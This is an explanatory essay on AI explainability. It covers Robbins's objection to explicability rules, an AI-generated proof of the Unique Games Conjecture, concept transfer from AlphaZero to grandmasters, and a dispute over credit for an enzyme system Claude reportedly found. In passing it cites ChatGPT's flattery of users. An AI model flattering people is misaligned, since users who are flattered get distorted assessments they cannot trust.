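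In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins objects to any general rule that AI must be explicable. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on the kind of system that makes it. A person refused a loan deserves reasons whether a bank clerk or a neural network refused it, and nobody needs reasons for a harmless decision. This argument fits chatbots well. The same model can suggest a film in one conversation and assess a job applicant in another, so it would make little sense to require an explanation for both or for neither.

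However, looking at decisions one by one can miss patterns like the one in the Facebook advertisements, or like ChatGPT's flattery.

Robbins also argues that explanations are useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable in a decision. If they know this, in Robbins's view, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need a learned system.

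This argument seems too strong, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing all the good ones. Doctors could see at once that asthma should not lower a pneumonia patient's predicted risk, but they could not have written a model as accurate as the networks. The difference in difficulty is even greater between checking a proof and finding one.

### Understanding a proof without understanding the model

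Lean can confirm that a theorem is true. Mathematicians also want to know why it is true and whether the same ideas could solve other problems, which Lean's verdict does not show.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Lean had accepted the proof, but apparently no human had yet understood it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. She thought OpenAI's paper was so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and it used a strange new code where she still hoped for a more natural one. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction achieved,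 it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

None of this required a mechanism explanation, because Moshkovitz wanted to understand the argument and the proof contained every step of it. Astra's account could help her even if it had nothing to do with how the proof was found, because she could compare the account with the proof.

The Aaronson-Ambainis proof became readable sooner. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had settled a special case that August, studied it and wrote an exposition for other researchers. They told PSI that the proof combined several lines of earlier work "in a rather magical way". They worked from the proof and didn't need access to Anthropic's model. Aaronson still did not know how much of the success was due to the model and how much to PSI's software around it. People can use the theorem without knowing this,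 though it matters to anyone who wants to build a similar system.

### Learning from a chess engine

A chess move shows much less about why it is good than a proof shows about why a theorem is true. Players can confirm that an engine's move is strong by playing on from the position, or by noting that the engine beats everyone, and still not know when to play a similar move themselves.

Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. They describe the experiment in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025):

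1. They compared AlphaZero's activations along the lines of play it chose with those along worse lines, and looked for patterns that separated the two. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.
2. They checked whether a concept could be taught, by training a weaker version of the network on example positions and seeing whether it then chose better moves in other positions that used the concept.
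3. They kept concepts that seemed to be new to people, because they fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between humans.
4. They gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, first to solve without help and then to study with AlphaZero's preferred moves. Finally, the grandmasters solved new positions based on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters did better on the new positions than they had at the start. Unlike Moshkovitz, they had no written argument to study. They had to learn the concepts from example moves, without verbal definitions, so researchers used AlphaZero's activations to choose which moves to show them. With only four players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle, and the experiment didn't test whether they went on to win more games. The result still suggests that looking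 inside a model can help people who already trust its answers.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a long row of repeated DNA. A similar pattern of repeats led scientists to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. Claude's agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports. One agent, reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye".

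Other biologists can look at the same DNA to confirm that the repeats exist. Finding out what the system does is harder. Anthropic doesn't know, and has not shown that the enzyme is active. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some biologists objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out its function.

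The main dispute, though, was about where the idea came from. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, said that he and colleagues in Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published this work, but they had shared some of it with Claude while using the model to write code and draft papers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) recounts that Mestre worried Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

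Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave Claude "only high-level direction". Its technical report adds that they directed the analysis after the search had ended.

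The technical report also partly explains the mechanism. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that transcripts of the search show Claude recognising the repeats in the DNA itself, and they link this ability to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence of how Claude noticed the repeats, but something in the training data could still have made Claude more likely to look there or to think the pattern important.

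The match between the two findings is not strong evidence of copying either, because the repeats really are in the DNA and two teams can find them independently. ChatGPT, by contrast, could hardly have produced the lyrics of nine songs by chance. Testing Mestre's worry would require searching Claude's training data for his team's unpublished work, which only Anthropic can do or allow. To judge how much people guided the agents, outsiders would need the full instructions and transcripts.

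Who noticed the enzyme first matters little to a biologist who wants to study it, but it affects the credit Mestre's team gets for four years of work. Mestre decided to stop using Claude, and other scientists may want to know whether they can safely discuss unpublished results with a chatbot.
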